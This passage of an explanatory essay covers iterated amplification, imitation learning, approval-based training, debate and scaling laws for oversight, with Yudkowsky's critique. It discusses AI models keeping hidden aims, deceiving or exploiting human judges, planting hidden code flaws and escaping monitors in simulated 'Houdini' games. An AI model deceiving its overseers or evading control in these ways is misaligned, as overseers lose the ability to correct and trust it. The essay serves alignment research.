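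The copies also have no careers or rivalries to manage, because training rewards each one only for solving the problem it is given. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics, so a team without politics ought to do at least as well.

The condition that copies need only "help *at all*" is slightly too weak, because the help has to outweigh what distillation loses. If the team does 10% better than X, and the next X falls 5% short of the team, the next X is about 4.5% better than X. If it falls 10% short, it is 1% worse than X.

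The claim about rival interests also can't support the safety argument, because it assumes that the copies are aligned. Aligned copies would have no conflicting aims to manage, but if distillation had given X a hidden aim, all the copies would share it and might cooperate very well in pursuing it.

Christiano also explained the scheme's demands to Filan by working backwards through training. Suppose developers train each model only when H and the existing assistants are together at least as smart as the model they are about to train. Tracing the training history backwards then gives a way to divide the hardest task the final model can do into simpler and simpler tasks, until a person can do each one unaided. The scheme requires such a division to exist, though it may be extremely slow to carry out. Ought, a non-profit that Christiano worked with, called the hope that arbitrarily complex tasks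 can be divided this way the Factored Cognition Hypothesis.

### The 2018 experiments

A reply under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* conceded that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than iterated amplification, and so more likely to be stable. It said this difference partly motivated the 2018 paper's experiments, which tested whether X could learn correct answers when its training targets kept changing and no outside result corrected them.

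Christiano and colleagues chose five tasks that a program can divide into simpler questions, and wrote that program to take H's place. The size of each task went from 8 to 64 during training. The table describes the largest versions, with some of the divisions simplified.

| Task | Question | How the program divides it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of x, given 64 definitions such as x := f(y, z)? | Look up the definition, ask for the values of y and z, then look up f | 6,000 |
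| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k applications of a rule that rearranges 64 items? | Ask about half as many applications, twice | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of f over all six-digit binary strings that match a pattern such as 0••1••? | Replace the first • with 0, then with 1, and add the two answers | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
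| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Ask for the first point on the path, then for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

For comparison, the researchers trained a network on the correct answers, which they could compute for all five tasks. Iterated amplification learned every task, at worst modestly more slowly than this network. The researchers had aimed to come close to ordinary supervised learning and hadn't expected to match it, because iterated amplification is meant for tasks where nobody has the correct answers.

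The methods differed most in how much outside help they needed. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed at most 24,000 calls to the program, a ratio of more than 400 to one even if "tens of millions" meant only ten million. X still trained on a very large number of examples, but H′ and X produced them without further help.

Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more calls. For instance, predicting how a person would divide up a question might take a high-quality language model, whereas H′ only had to predict a short program.

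The method needed about twice as much computation per question as training alone. Each training answer took between 3 and 10 calls to H′ and X, and the researchers used each answer about 10 times before discarding it. Generating the data therefore took about as much computation as training on it. They generated the data in parallel on a separate machine, so it didn't add to the training time. They also had X process each context once and then answer many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster.

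Training started with problems of size 8 and moved to larger ones whenever X matched at least 85% of its targets. The supervised network needed a similar progression to learn in a reasonable time. The 85% threshold measured agreement with the amplified system, not correctness, so X could have passed it by copying wrong answers. The researchers measured accuracy separately, on test problems whose correct answers they knew.

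### Permutation powering, step by step

A small example shows how the answers build up. A rule σ on eight items sends item 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7, and 7 back to 1, and rearranges the other four among themselves. The question is where item 1 ends up after σ is applied ten times.

1. For two applications, the program needs no help from X. It looks up σ(1) = 4 and σ(4) = 2, so σ²(1) = 2. X learns this answer and others like it.
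2. For five applications, the program asks X for σ²(1) and gets 2, then asks for σ²(2) and gets 1. One more application, which the program looks up, takes 1 to 4. So σ⁵(1) = 4, and X learns that as well.
3. For ten applications, the program asks X for σ⁵(1) and gets 4, then asks for σ⁵(4) and gets 2. The answer is 2.

Without X, the program would look up σ ten times for this question and 63 times for the largest power in the experiments. With a trained X, it makes two calls to X and one lookup, even for the largest power.

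Item 1 returns to its starting place every four applications, so ten applications have the same effect as two. The program has no rule for spotting such cycles, but X could in principle learn to use them as a shortcut. The researchers measured whether X's answers were right, not how X reached them.

They plotted accuracy separately for each band of powers. The amplified system soon became almost perfect at two or three applications, which it can handle without X. Higher bands followed in order, since each depends on the one below. X was always less accurate than the amplified system it copied. That system was slightly less accurate on each band than X was on the band below, because it needed several correct answers from X to get one right. If X were right 99% of the time on powers from 16 to 31, and its errors were independent, two calls would both be right about 98% of the time. Over five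 bands, these losses stayed small enough for X to learn the task.

This is good evidence that the loop can be stable without an outside score, at least when the program in H's place divides every question correctly. But Christiano and colleagues write that their experiments "don't shed any light" on whether people can divide up interesting real-world tasks, or on whether a model could learn the messy decompositions that people would use. They also suspect that many important applications would train X to maximise a reward learned from the amplified system, which the experiments didn't try.

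The experiments don't test the claim about alignment either. Unlike a person comparing transit systems, a program that halves an exponent has no values or blind spots for X to pick up, and it only answers questions that have one right answer.

### How confident the proponents were

Christiano's best-known estimate is from March 2017, when he wrote that there was "a very good chance, perhaps as high as 50%", that his basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art agents by model-free reinforcement learning. A model-free agent learns what to do directly, without using a model of the world to plan ahead. The strategy combined amplification with a learned reward and methods for keeping the agent safe in unfamiliar situations, so the estimate was not for imitation alone. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* later quoted the figure in a discussion of safe distillation.

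In the same 2017 post, he called the scheme "extremely incomplete" and said its largest technical uncertainty was probably robustness, meaning good behaviour outside the training conditions. He was also unsure how to extend the scheme to agents that plan extensively, and expected this to be a sticking point. He seems to have become more hopeful about amplification itself. In October 2016 he had rated it less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined, but a year later he thought that designing a form of amplification that preserves alignment was "a tractable problem today".

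Cost matters to the case as well, since developers may not use a safe method that is much slower than its rivals. In 2017 Christiano gave an example of an overhead he would be happy with:

10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 20%

The first 10% covers learning the reward and making the agent robust. The rest comes from consulting the amplified overseer once for every 10,000 runs of the agent, with each consultation using 1,000 times the resources of a run. The 2018 experiments had an overhead of about 100%, well above this. Christiano also wrote that a method ten times slower than its rivals would be almost certain to fail.

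One commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* was much less hopeful about a version that distils only by supervised learning, plus whatever it takes to make that safe. They estimated how much longer one laboratory would need to build a highly capable system this way than without the safety restriction, giving a 5% chance that it would take at most twice as long, 30% at most ten times as long, and 60% at most a hundred times as long. These were guesses, and the commenter knew of no strong evidence either way.

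By December 2021 Christiano was describing amplification and debate as techniques he had worked on in the past. He told Filan that he was still very interested in using AI systems to help people evaluate harder and harder answers, but he no longer thought dividing questions was enough by itself. His example was the height of the Eiffel Tower. No series of simpler questions leads to the number unless somebody looks at the tower or reads about it. A neural network learns a huge number of such facts during training, and a person who only has assistants to reason with can't recover them.

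People could in principle go through all the network's training data and draw their own conclusions. But the scheme only works if the trained X can also do every piece of that work, and a model that has learned the height of the tower hasn't necessarily learned how to find it out.

Christiano responded by adding a separate search for knowledge, which he calls imitative generalisation. Training would search for a reference manual that helps people predict the data well. People would then take the manual as given and use it to answer questions they couldn't otherwise answer. He thought that a manual written in plain text would fall well short of this. A network can hold a simulation with a billion numbers, and finding the right billion numbers in written form is much harder than training the network. Even with such a manual, a reader might be able to say where every atom is but not where the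 people are.

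## Two alternatives: copying unaided people, and rewarding what people approve

Developers who doubt that amplification preserves a person's aims could leave it out and train a model only to copy what unaided people do, but the model would then probably not exceed human ability. Developers who doubt that copying can keep up with more capable models could keep the amplified overseer, but have it grade the model's answers instead of supplying answers to copy. Unlike copying, grading gives the model a score to maximise.

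### Copying people without amplifying them

The main advocate of plain imitation is Michael Cohen, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and argue that very few people who did would then accept human extinction. A model that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person. Since training pushes an imitator to be indistinguishable from people, a highly capable imitator very probably wouldn't do this.

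The argument covers only extinction. An accurate imitator could still lie, cut corners or commit fraud, since people do. The argument also depends on the imitation being good, so most of the dispute is about whether something inside the imitator could take over its behaviour. Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that it could. One is that training might produce a model with hidden aims, and two others concern planning.

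The AI researcher David Krueger argued that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". A learner that favours simple explanations might therefore interpret a person's competent behaviour as optimal. In a similar situation, it would then do whatever best achieved X, which could include taking control of everyone else's resources.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner has to explain all of its data. A theory on which people act like people in most situations but optimally in a few is more complicated than one on which they act like people throughout. No one has ever behaved optimally in the extreme sense the argument needs. Even the effort to make ever smaller computer chips looks nothing like taking over the world to be sure of success.

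This reply is persuasive about the explanation that best fits the data, but Krueger was thinking of a messier case, in which a neural network learns in jumps and might grasp planning in general before it learns how limited human planning is. The reply doesn't rule out a dangerous period partway through training, although a half-trained model can do little harm unless someone lets it act.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of amplification, made the other argument. An imitator has to predict people who plan, so it must contain some ability to work out how to achieve a given goal. That part of the program might find that control over humans helps achieve almost any goal, and pursue that control.

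Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns only a plan. Suppose the imitator uses the routine to predict how a manager would get some computers made. The routine might return a series of emails, but no computers get made unless another part of the program sends the emails. Sending them would not help the program predict the manager, and neither would using the routine to find plans that involve changing the memory of the machine it runs on. The answer works well for a routine with clear inputs and outputs, but a trained network may not have such clear boundaries between its parts, which would weaken the answer.

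### Handing control back to the person

Even a good imitator will meet situations that its training didn't cover. Earlier theoretical work on imitation assumed that the learner could start again after a mistake. Cohen's proposal doesn't need this assumption, because training never ends. At every step, either the person or the model acts.

The model holds many hypotheses about how the person chooses actions, each with a probability that it updates whenever the person acts. Before each step, it estimates how much it would learn from seeing the person's next choice. If the estimate is above a threshold, the person acts, and otherwise the model does. In a strange situation, the hypotheses tend to predict different actions, so control returns to the person. Unpredictability alone isn't enough to return control. For example, if the model assigns all its probability to the hypothesis that the person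 is tossing a fair coin, its estimate of what it would learn from the next toss is zero.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, developed a version with proofs, which uses disagreement between the leading hypotheses in place of expected learning:

1. The model ranks its hypotheses by probability. It keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it, where α is a small constant.
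2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These usually add up to less than one, and the person acts with the probability left over.

Suppose the model keeps two hypotheses. One gives a 70% chance that the person turns left and a 30% chance that they turn right, and the other gives 50% to each. The model has a 50% chance of turning left, a 30% chance of turning right and a 20% chance of asking the person. If both hypotheses had given the same figures, it wouldn't have asked.

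As long as the true hypothesis is among those the model keeps, the model is never more likely than the person to take an action by itself, so it never takes an action that the person would be certain to avoid.

Write w for the probability that the model gives the true hypothesis at the start. The true hypothesis stays in the set for ever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. If θₜ is the probability of asking the person at step t, and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

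E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

where E means the expected value. Because the sum is finite, requests for help must become rarer, although they may never stop. Cohen and colleagues also bound the chance of bad events. If an event would be extremely unlikely with the person acting throughout, it is also unlikely with the imitator acting, and the bound goes to zero as the event's probability under the person does.

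The proofs assume that one of the hypotheses describes the person exactly. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic, and hope that a close approximation would be enough. The developer must also choose a suitable α without knowing w. The result about bad events also requires that the world and the person respond to an action in the same way no matter who took it.

They tried the method on a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. Each of the 531,441 hypotheses assigns a value of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 to each of twelve probabilities, such as how often a client wants a Michelin star. Clients quit if they see strong evidence that the recommendations don't follow their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the agent for help 487 times on average, and no client quit. Clients want a recommendation on only three steps in eight, so the agent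 handled about 4% of their requests.

The guarantees are far looser than this performance. With the α they used, 10⁻¹⁴, and equal starting probabilities, the chance of ever dropping the true hypothesis is at most about five in a billion. But the bound on requests for help is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum it limits couldn't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length even if the imitator asked for help at every step. The bound on bad events is also weak here, falling below 1 only for events whose probability under the agent has more than 10¹⁹ zeros after the decimal point. The theorem is evidence that safe imitation without restarts is possible in principle, but it doesn't give developers a safety margin they could rely on.

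Plain imitation is also limited to human-level work, though it can do that work faster and in many copies. Suppose an imitator of a skilled negotiator and a program that plans for itself both face the same supplier. The planner can model the supplier directly and test many approaches on the model. The imitator has to predict what the negotiator would do, so it works from the negotiator's rougher impression of the supplier.

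Cohen has considered whether copies could stop other developers from deploying something dangerous. He was pretty sure that seven billion would be enough and thought further discussion might convince him that 1,000 would be, but he wasn't ready to defend a low number. Much faster copies pose another problem, because the people who supply the training data can't read everything the copies read. Cohen suggested that these people might have time to review only the last hundred or so steps, and withdrew an earlier idea that the imitator could learn new skills from a textbook.

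In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano's answer to the human-level limit is that the people being copied can use AI systems themselves. This is amplification again, and the imitator may be unable to match people who have that help.

### When the imitator can't match its target

A copycat is attractive because it "never does anything you wouldn't do". Christiano argues in Arbital's *Against mimicry* that this holds only if the copy is nearly exact, and that most realistic systems won't be able to copy people exactly in any rich setting.

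His example is a robot that learns to stack blocks by imitating a person. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time.

The usual imitation loss leads to the same result. The robot can't reproduce a three-second success, so its loss is high on 95% of the examples whatever it does. It can reduce its loss only on the other 5%, where the person fails, and it does this best by always failing. Stacking the blocks slowly doesn't reduce the loss, because the person never does it.

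This matters more for amplification than for plain imitation, because X has to copy a team that is more capable than X. X might fail to match the team's estimate of a transit system's cost but still learn to copy the estimate's layout and confident tone. The loss measures how far X's answers are from the team's, but doesn't distinguish harmless shortfalls from dangerous ones.

Cohen replied that an imitator will eventually learn whatever it can from the person. He thought that wanting the robot to find its own way of stacking the blocks amounted to wanting a safe system more capable than an imitator. This is a fair defence of accurate imitation, but it doesn't help with a robot that can't move its arm quickly enough, however long it trains.

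Christiano proposed a partial fix in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, in which the person performs the task in a way that the model can copy. The proposal is a game between Hugh, the human, Arthur, the model, and Eva, another model that tries to tell their work apart. Hugh and Arthur each try to make Eva mistake one for the other, but Hugh must always complete the task.

In the block-stacking example, Eva would soon notice that anyone who finishes in three seconds is Hugh. Hugh would slow down to ten seconds, and Arthur could then pass for Hugh by stacking the blocks successfully. Nobody has to reward Arthur for stacking the blocks, so Arthur gains nothing from stacking them by a harmful method. Hugh would avoid catastrophic behaviour, so if Eva can recognise it, she can use it to identify Arthur.

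Hugh needs to know which of his behaviours reveal that he is human. In a video game where Arthur can't collect stars, Eva might learn that anyone with a star is human, and Hugh would have to discover this before he could stop collecting them. The players also need a shared way of doing the task. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can cross a room, but Arthur can't learn to do so from this game. Christiano calls what they can do in the same way the "intersection" of their abilities, and it may be much weaker than either of them. Reaching Arthur's full ability would take further rounds of training with AI help, and Christiano was less confident in these than in similar rounds based on approval.

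### Rewarding what the overseer approves

The other response to the stacking problem is to have a person rate what the robot does. Almost anyone would rate a slow success above a fallen pile. Christiano considered this a sensible fallback, and the only one researchers really understood at the time, but he hoped to avoid some of the problems of maximising a score.

In approval-based training, X gives an answer and the overseer scores it, usually with AI help. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the transit example, X would propose a design, and H would ask copies of X about the design's costs and risks before scoring it. H never has to produce a design. Each score applies to a single answer, so training doesn't reward X for what happens afterwards.

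Recursive reward modelling, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues set out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), builds on the same idea. People give feedback on a model's behaviour, a second model learns to predict that feedback, and the first model trains to maximise the prediction. When people can't judge the work unaided, they use models trained earlier in this way as assistants. A model trained to check construction budgets, for instance, could help people judge the work of a model that designs transit systems.

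In both methods, the score measures whether an answer convinces the judge. Giving a good answer may usually be the easiest way to convince a careful judge, but a design that hides an awkward cost might convince H just as well. Hubinger is most concerned about bad ideas whose flaws take a long time to appear. People will notice that the training has gone wrong if an idea fails quickly, but approval-based training will look better than it is if the flaw takes years to appear, as it might in a transit system.

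One way to limit the damage is to keep the model fairly close to an attempted imitation of H during reward training. Christiano thought both this and meeting halfway were tricky but possibly helpful. He also thought designers would have to make the overseer harder to fool anyway, because amplification also searches among options. A critic answered that a search run by the overseer is safer than one built into training, because the overseer knows the particular situation and can decide how many options to consider, whereas the training algorithm applies the same pressure everywhere.

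Hubinger compares the ideal end points of the two forms of amplification. The end point of imitative amplification, HCH, contains only people, so its safety depends on which people take part and what they do. The end point of approval-based amplification alternates people with models that try to win their human judges' approval. Showing that this tree is safe would require predicting the behaviour of many such models, any of which might be exploiting its judge. Hubinger also expects that rewarding X for approval could make it more prone to deception and more likely to hide information from H during checks.

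In return, approval-based training may be more efficient and produce more capable models. Judging an answer is generally easier than producing one, so a person's mark may contain more useful information than an automatic comparison with a target answer. X could also find ideas that nobody in a tree of people would have thought of, as long as a person could recognise their value. Hubinger is unsure about both advantages, because a powerful language model could make the automatic comparison informative too, and some of the new ideas might be nonsense that appeals to people.

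He also describes a version between the two, in which H scores each answer by how close it is to what H would have said before seeing it. The ideal end point of approval-based amplification is then HCH again. But H can no longer give extra credit for an answer better than H's own, and being able to do so was much of the reason for using approval.

### Debate as a game tree

Debate is meant to make the judge harder to fool by rewarding a second model for finding flaws. In the basic game described by Irving and colleagues, two models see a question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Each model is trained to win, usually against a copy of itself. Once deployed, the system can give its opening answer without a debate.

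Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't need to think of the passport problem or the express service, because Alice and Bob raise them.

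All the debates that could follow from a question form a game tree. With six turns and ten possible statements at each turn, the tree has a million endings, but the judge sees only one debate. That debate is evidence about the whole tree because each player chose the strongest reply available, much as a single game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening was better. If the players are weak, the debate is little evidence about the tree.

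In AlphaGo Zero, the rules of Go decide who won when a game ends, whereas in debate a person decides. The person may be wrong, but has only one line of argument to judge, and the players try to steer that argument towards a point the person can judge correctly.

Irving and colleagues give an example in which that last judgement is simple. Alice says how many prime numbers there are up to a million, and how many are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice divides that half again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge needs to check the arithmetic along the way and whether that number is prime.

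Debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a hypothesis to test. The claim fails for obfuscated arguments, whose flaw an honest opponent can't find with a reasonable amount of work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a version of debate that limits how much work the honest model has to do. For the problems its protocols cover, the model arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected score whatever strategy its opponent uses, even when the honest model's computing time is limited.

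Irving and colleagues' own experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only a few pixels, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about what a pixel showed, so they had less scope for deception than they would in a debate using words.

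### Debate as a source of rewards

In later experiments with language models, debate tended to help when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and helped less when the judge could see everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the second situation, using problems whose answers they could check with a program.

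A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and an argument for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, wrote a reply agreeing or disagreeing, with reasons. A weaker model then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. The baseline, called consultancy, was otherwise the same but had no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from examples.

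The researchers scored the judge's labels by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". The F1 score for each label combines how often the judge is right when it gives that label with the share of solutions deserving the label that receive it. A judge therefore can't score well by approving everything.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Change from adding a critic |
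|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from chance. The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, and they treat this as the more reliable figure.

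In the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong solutions that the judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. For training, this is more valuable than rejecting fewer correct solutions, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to produce more like it.

Elasky and colleagues found that pairs improved only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Among the correct judgements that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had checked the solution for itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic and 16–31% with one. In all five pairs the strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so the general rule that judging is easier than producing didn't predict where debate would help.

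Longer debates did not help either. A judge who saw only the critic's opening position did as well as one who also read the later exchanges, and in the three pairs that improved, the two versions gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. The theoretical case for debate depends on long lines of argument, because each extra round lets the judge settle harder questions. This experiment supports only a single independent check of an answer, though its problems may not have needed more.

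With five pairs, the explanation in terms of critic and judge is only a plausible hypothesis. Elasky and colleagues also measured only the quality of the labels and didn't train a model on them, so the proposer couldn't learn to exploit the judge.

### Oversight across a widening gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how well a weaker model can oversee a stronger one as the difference between them grows. They had language models play four games, each between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it. Every model received one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. If these ratings are G and H, the Guard's chance of winning is

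p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's preferences between models' answers. They fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each game, and used them to estimate the Guard's chances against a Houdini rated 400 points higher in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
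|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a secret killer by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the right side of a debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Success generally falls further as the gap widens. Debate's 51.7% success rate is much the highest, but it is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games. The fitted lines for debate are more encouraging, since stronger models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters.

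The figures already reflect the best use of a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so the probabilities of success at each step are multiplied together. Whether a chain helps depends on how good Guards are at the game compared with Houdinis of the same general ability.

Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles, and that the final Houdini is 400 points ahead of the first Guard in ability. If Guards and Houdinis of equal ability are evenly matched, a single Guard facing the final Houdini wins 9% of the time. A chain of two steps, each across a gap of 200 points, succeeds 24% of the time at each step and only 6% overall. Now suppose Guards have a 400-point advantage at equal ability. A single Guard then wins half the time, while the two-step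 chain succeeds 76% of the time at each step and 58% overall. With three steps, the overall chance falls to 56%. Splitting the gap into smaller steps therefore helps only when the overseer starts with an advantage, and even then too many steps reduce the chance of success.

The estimates for the four games are rough because the researchers told the models to behave adversarially instead of training them to, and treated the steps of a chain as independent. In the programming game, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their hidden flaws worked, and the working flaws were no harder to detect. Each overseer in the chain is a single model that an earlier overseer has approved, whereas in amplification H takes part in every round and can call on many copies of the current model. Engels and colleagues didn't test how much that would help.

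## The case that the scheme cannot work as described

Engels and colleagues tested overseers that were weaker than their opponents. Christiano intends amplification to prevent this by giving H enough copies of X to stay ahead of the model in training. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2018 that no version of the scheme can do this safely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, published his critique with Christiano's replies between its paragraphs.

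In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky warns that he may be criticising his own misreading. His main complaint is that the parts of the scheme don't fit together, and he sees no single set of choices that answers every difficulty at once. Christiano can answer each difficulty separately, but the answer tends to make another worse. For example, people in the tree could do harder work if each had a month to think, but developers couldn't collect enough training examples that took a month each.

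### Good people operating a machine

The induction argument for amplification works only if a team of aligned copies is also aligned as a team. Christiano accepts that this doesn't happen automatically, as the example of the miscounted YouTube views showed. Yudkowsky doubts it for a more general reason. He holds that people's good intentions affect only what they understand.

Yudkowsky borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which an English speaker sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The replies make sense to Chinese speakers, but the person in the room doesn't understand them. Searle used it to argue about whether computers understand anything. Yudkowsky adds that the person can't influence the conversation, even to order a meal they would like.

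According to Yudkowsky, Christiano once described the full tree as people who live for one day and pass around each other's phone numbers, with nobody aware of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". If kind and honest people carry out the steps of a Turing machine, their kindness has no effect on what the program does. Letting them write a different symbol when they object doesn't help, because they can't tell which symbols lead to harm.

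This counterexample refutes the claim that any system of aligned parts is aligned, so an argument that amplification preserves alignment needs another premise. Christiano's premise is that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, which a careful design could avoid. When a commenter accused him of claiming to have already removed those pressures, he replied that removing them was his goal and listed three he was still struggling with. People in the tree may deliberately run searches to keep the system competitive. Some ideas may spread through the tree just because they are good at spreading. Harmful planning may also sometimes appear in the copied person's behaviour.

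Another commenter pointed out that companies produce work that no single employee could, yet are only moderately misaligned, because their executives have a rough idea of the whole. A tree of people could have executives too if one person could understand enough of the problem in the time available, but Yudkowsky chose his test case to make that as hard as possible.

### The one-day mathematicians

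Training moves a neural network's weights downhill on the loss. The slope gives the direction, and second derivatives, which measure how the slope changes, help determine how far to go. A network with a million weights has a trillion second derivatives, and the full table of them is called the Hessian. Hessian-free optimisation, which James Martens introduced for deep networks in 2010, uses this information without writing out the table.

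Hessian-free optimisation was already obsolete by 2018. Yudkowsky picked it because it has no everyday equivalent. People can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but he knew of no metaphor that would explain this method well enough for someone who hadn't really learned calculus to use it in a design.

Yudkowsky imagined agents that each start the day knowing only arithmetic, are clever enough to understand algebra by the evening, and then stop. He asked how any number of them, working one after another, could invent Hessian-free optimisation. The only way he saw was for them to blindly operate a program that is itself a general intelligence, but then the program would do the inventing and the agents' intentions would be irrelevant. He wasn't even sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

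Christiano suggested an experiment, though not on Hessian-free optimisation itself, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He expected to manage other tasks that looked even harder to him. He thought there was a good chance that people could learn, with moderate practice, to break such tasks into tiny pieces without becoming mere components of a machine.

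In the comments under the critique, one reader worried that people in the tree would become "human transistors", each doing something too small to understand. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists who each thought for a week, in sequence, could really fail to match one scientist who thought for a year. The reader agreed that they could probably match that scientist, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, even though the ten million would have about 190 years of thinking time in total.

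The reader argued that a scientist with a week can spend a day or two learning what others have found and then add to it. Nobody can learn enough in ten minutes, so the knowledge ends up spread over many people, none of whom understands the result.

Christiano replied that people can divide knowledge among themselves and still reason with it. One person could keep track of constraint A on a theory, another could keep track of constraint B, and a third could reason about "the theory that satisfies both". He was more concerned about theories that a group finds by mechanical search and keeps only because they predict well, since such a theory might contain a harmful optimiser. A harmful optimiser has to reason about how to do harm, and he thought people could detect this if they could break that reasoning into pieces. This reply assumes that the checking can be divided up, which is the claim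 in dispute. But Christiano expected the check to be easier than the original search, so he thought the induction could still work.

This part of the dispute is about what people can do. Christiano expected good demonstrations within one to two years if he was right about tasks such as Hessian-free optimisation. When a reader asked two years later whether they had appeared, he said he thought not. He reported reasonable progress on easier questions in physics, but said it was much slower than he had hoped, mostly for reasons to do with people and institutions. The delay counts somewhat against him, as he acknowledged, but nobody had tried the hard case and failed.

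*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI agents that do safety research. Even if each piece of research is correct, someone could combine the pieces wrongly and become overconfident that a system is safe. Two of the paper's reasons for expecting undetected errors apply directly to amplification. First, training against human reviewers leaves the mistakes those reviewers are least likely to catch. Second, models that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes, and every assistant in a tree of copies of X has the same weights.

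### No result to correct the overseer

The people in the tree may be wrong even if they understand what they are doing, and they have no game results to correct them, as AlphaGo Zero does. Yudkowsky uses an imaginary Go program to show why this matters.

The Go program is a recurrent network, which feeds its internal state back into itself. Its moves get somewhat better if it runs for more steps. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps. The first network then runs for another 200 steps from that state, the second learns to jump to the new state, and so on. A naive designer might expect the play to keep improving, assuming that the original network was optimizing for winning.

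The procedure fails if the first network stops improving at some point, however many more rounds are run. Suppose the network first gives a position a 40% chance of winning, and each round moves its estimate half the remaining distance to 70%. Its next three estimates would be 55%, 62.5% and about 66%. If the true chance is 20%, every round makes the estimate worse, and the second network learns to reproduce each estimate. AlphaGo Zero would lose four out of five games from such positions, and those losses would pull its estimate back down.

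Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection because he thought people would eventually converge on good enough answers, even if each had only a short time. Yudkowsky granted that relying on the person's own opinion is also what it means for amplification to preserve alignment, since no outside score pulls the system towards a different aim. But the system can then become only as good as the opinion the person would eventually reach.

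Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano. But as he understood it, the scheme would use people who lived for a day, and its first agents would be less intelligent than an average person. He is right that nothing corrects such a system automatically. Whether it would settle on good answers anyway is an empirical question, which the 2018 experiments couldn't answer because the program standing in for H divided every question correctly.

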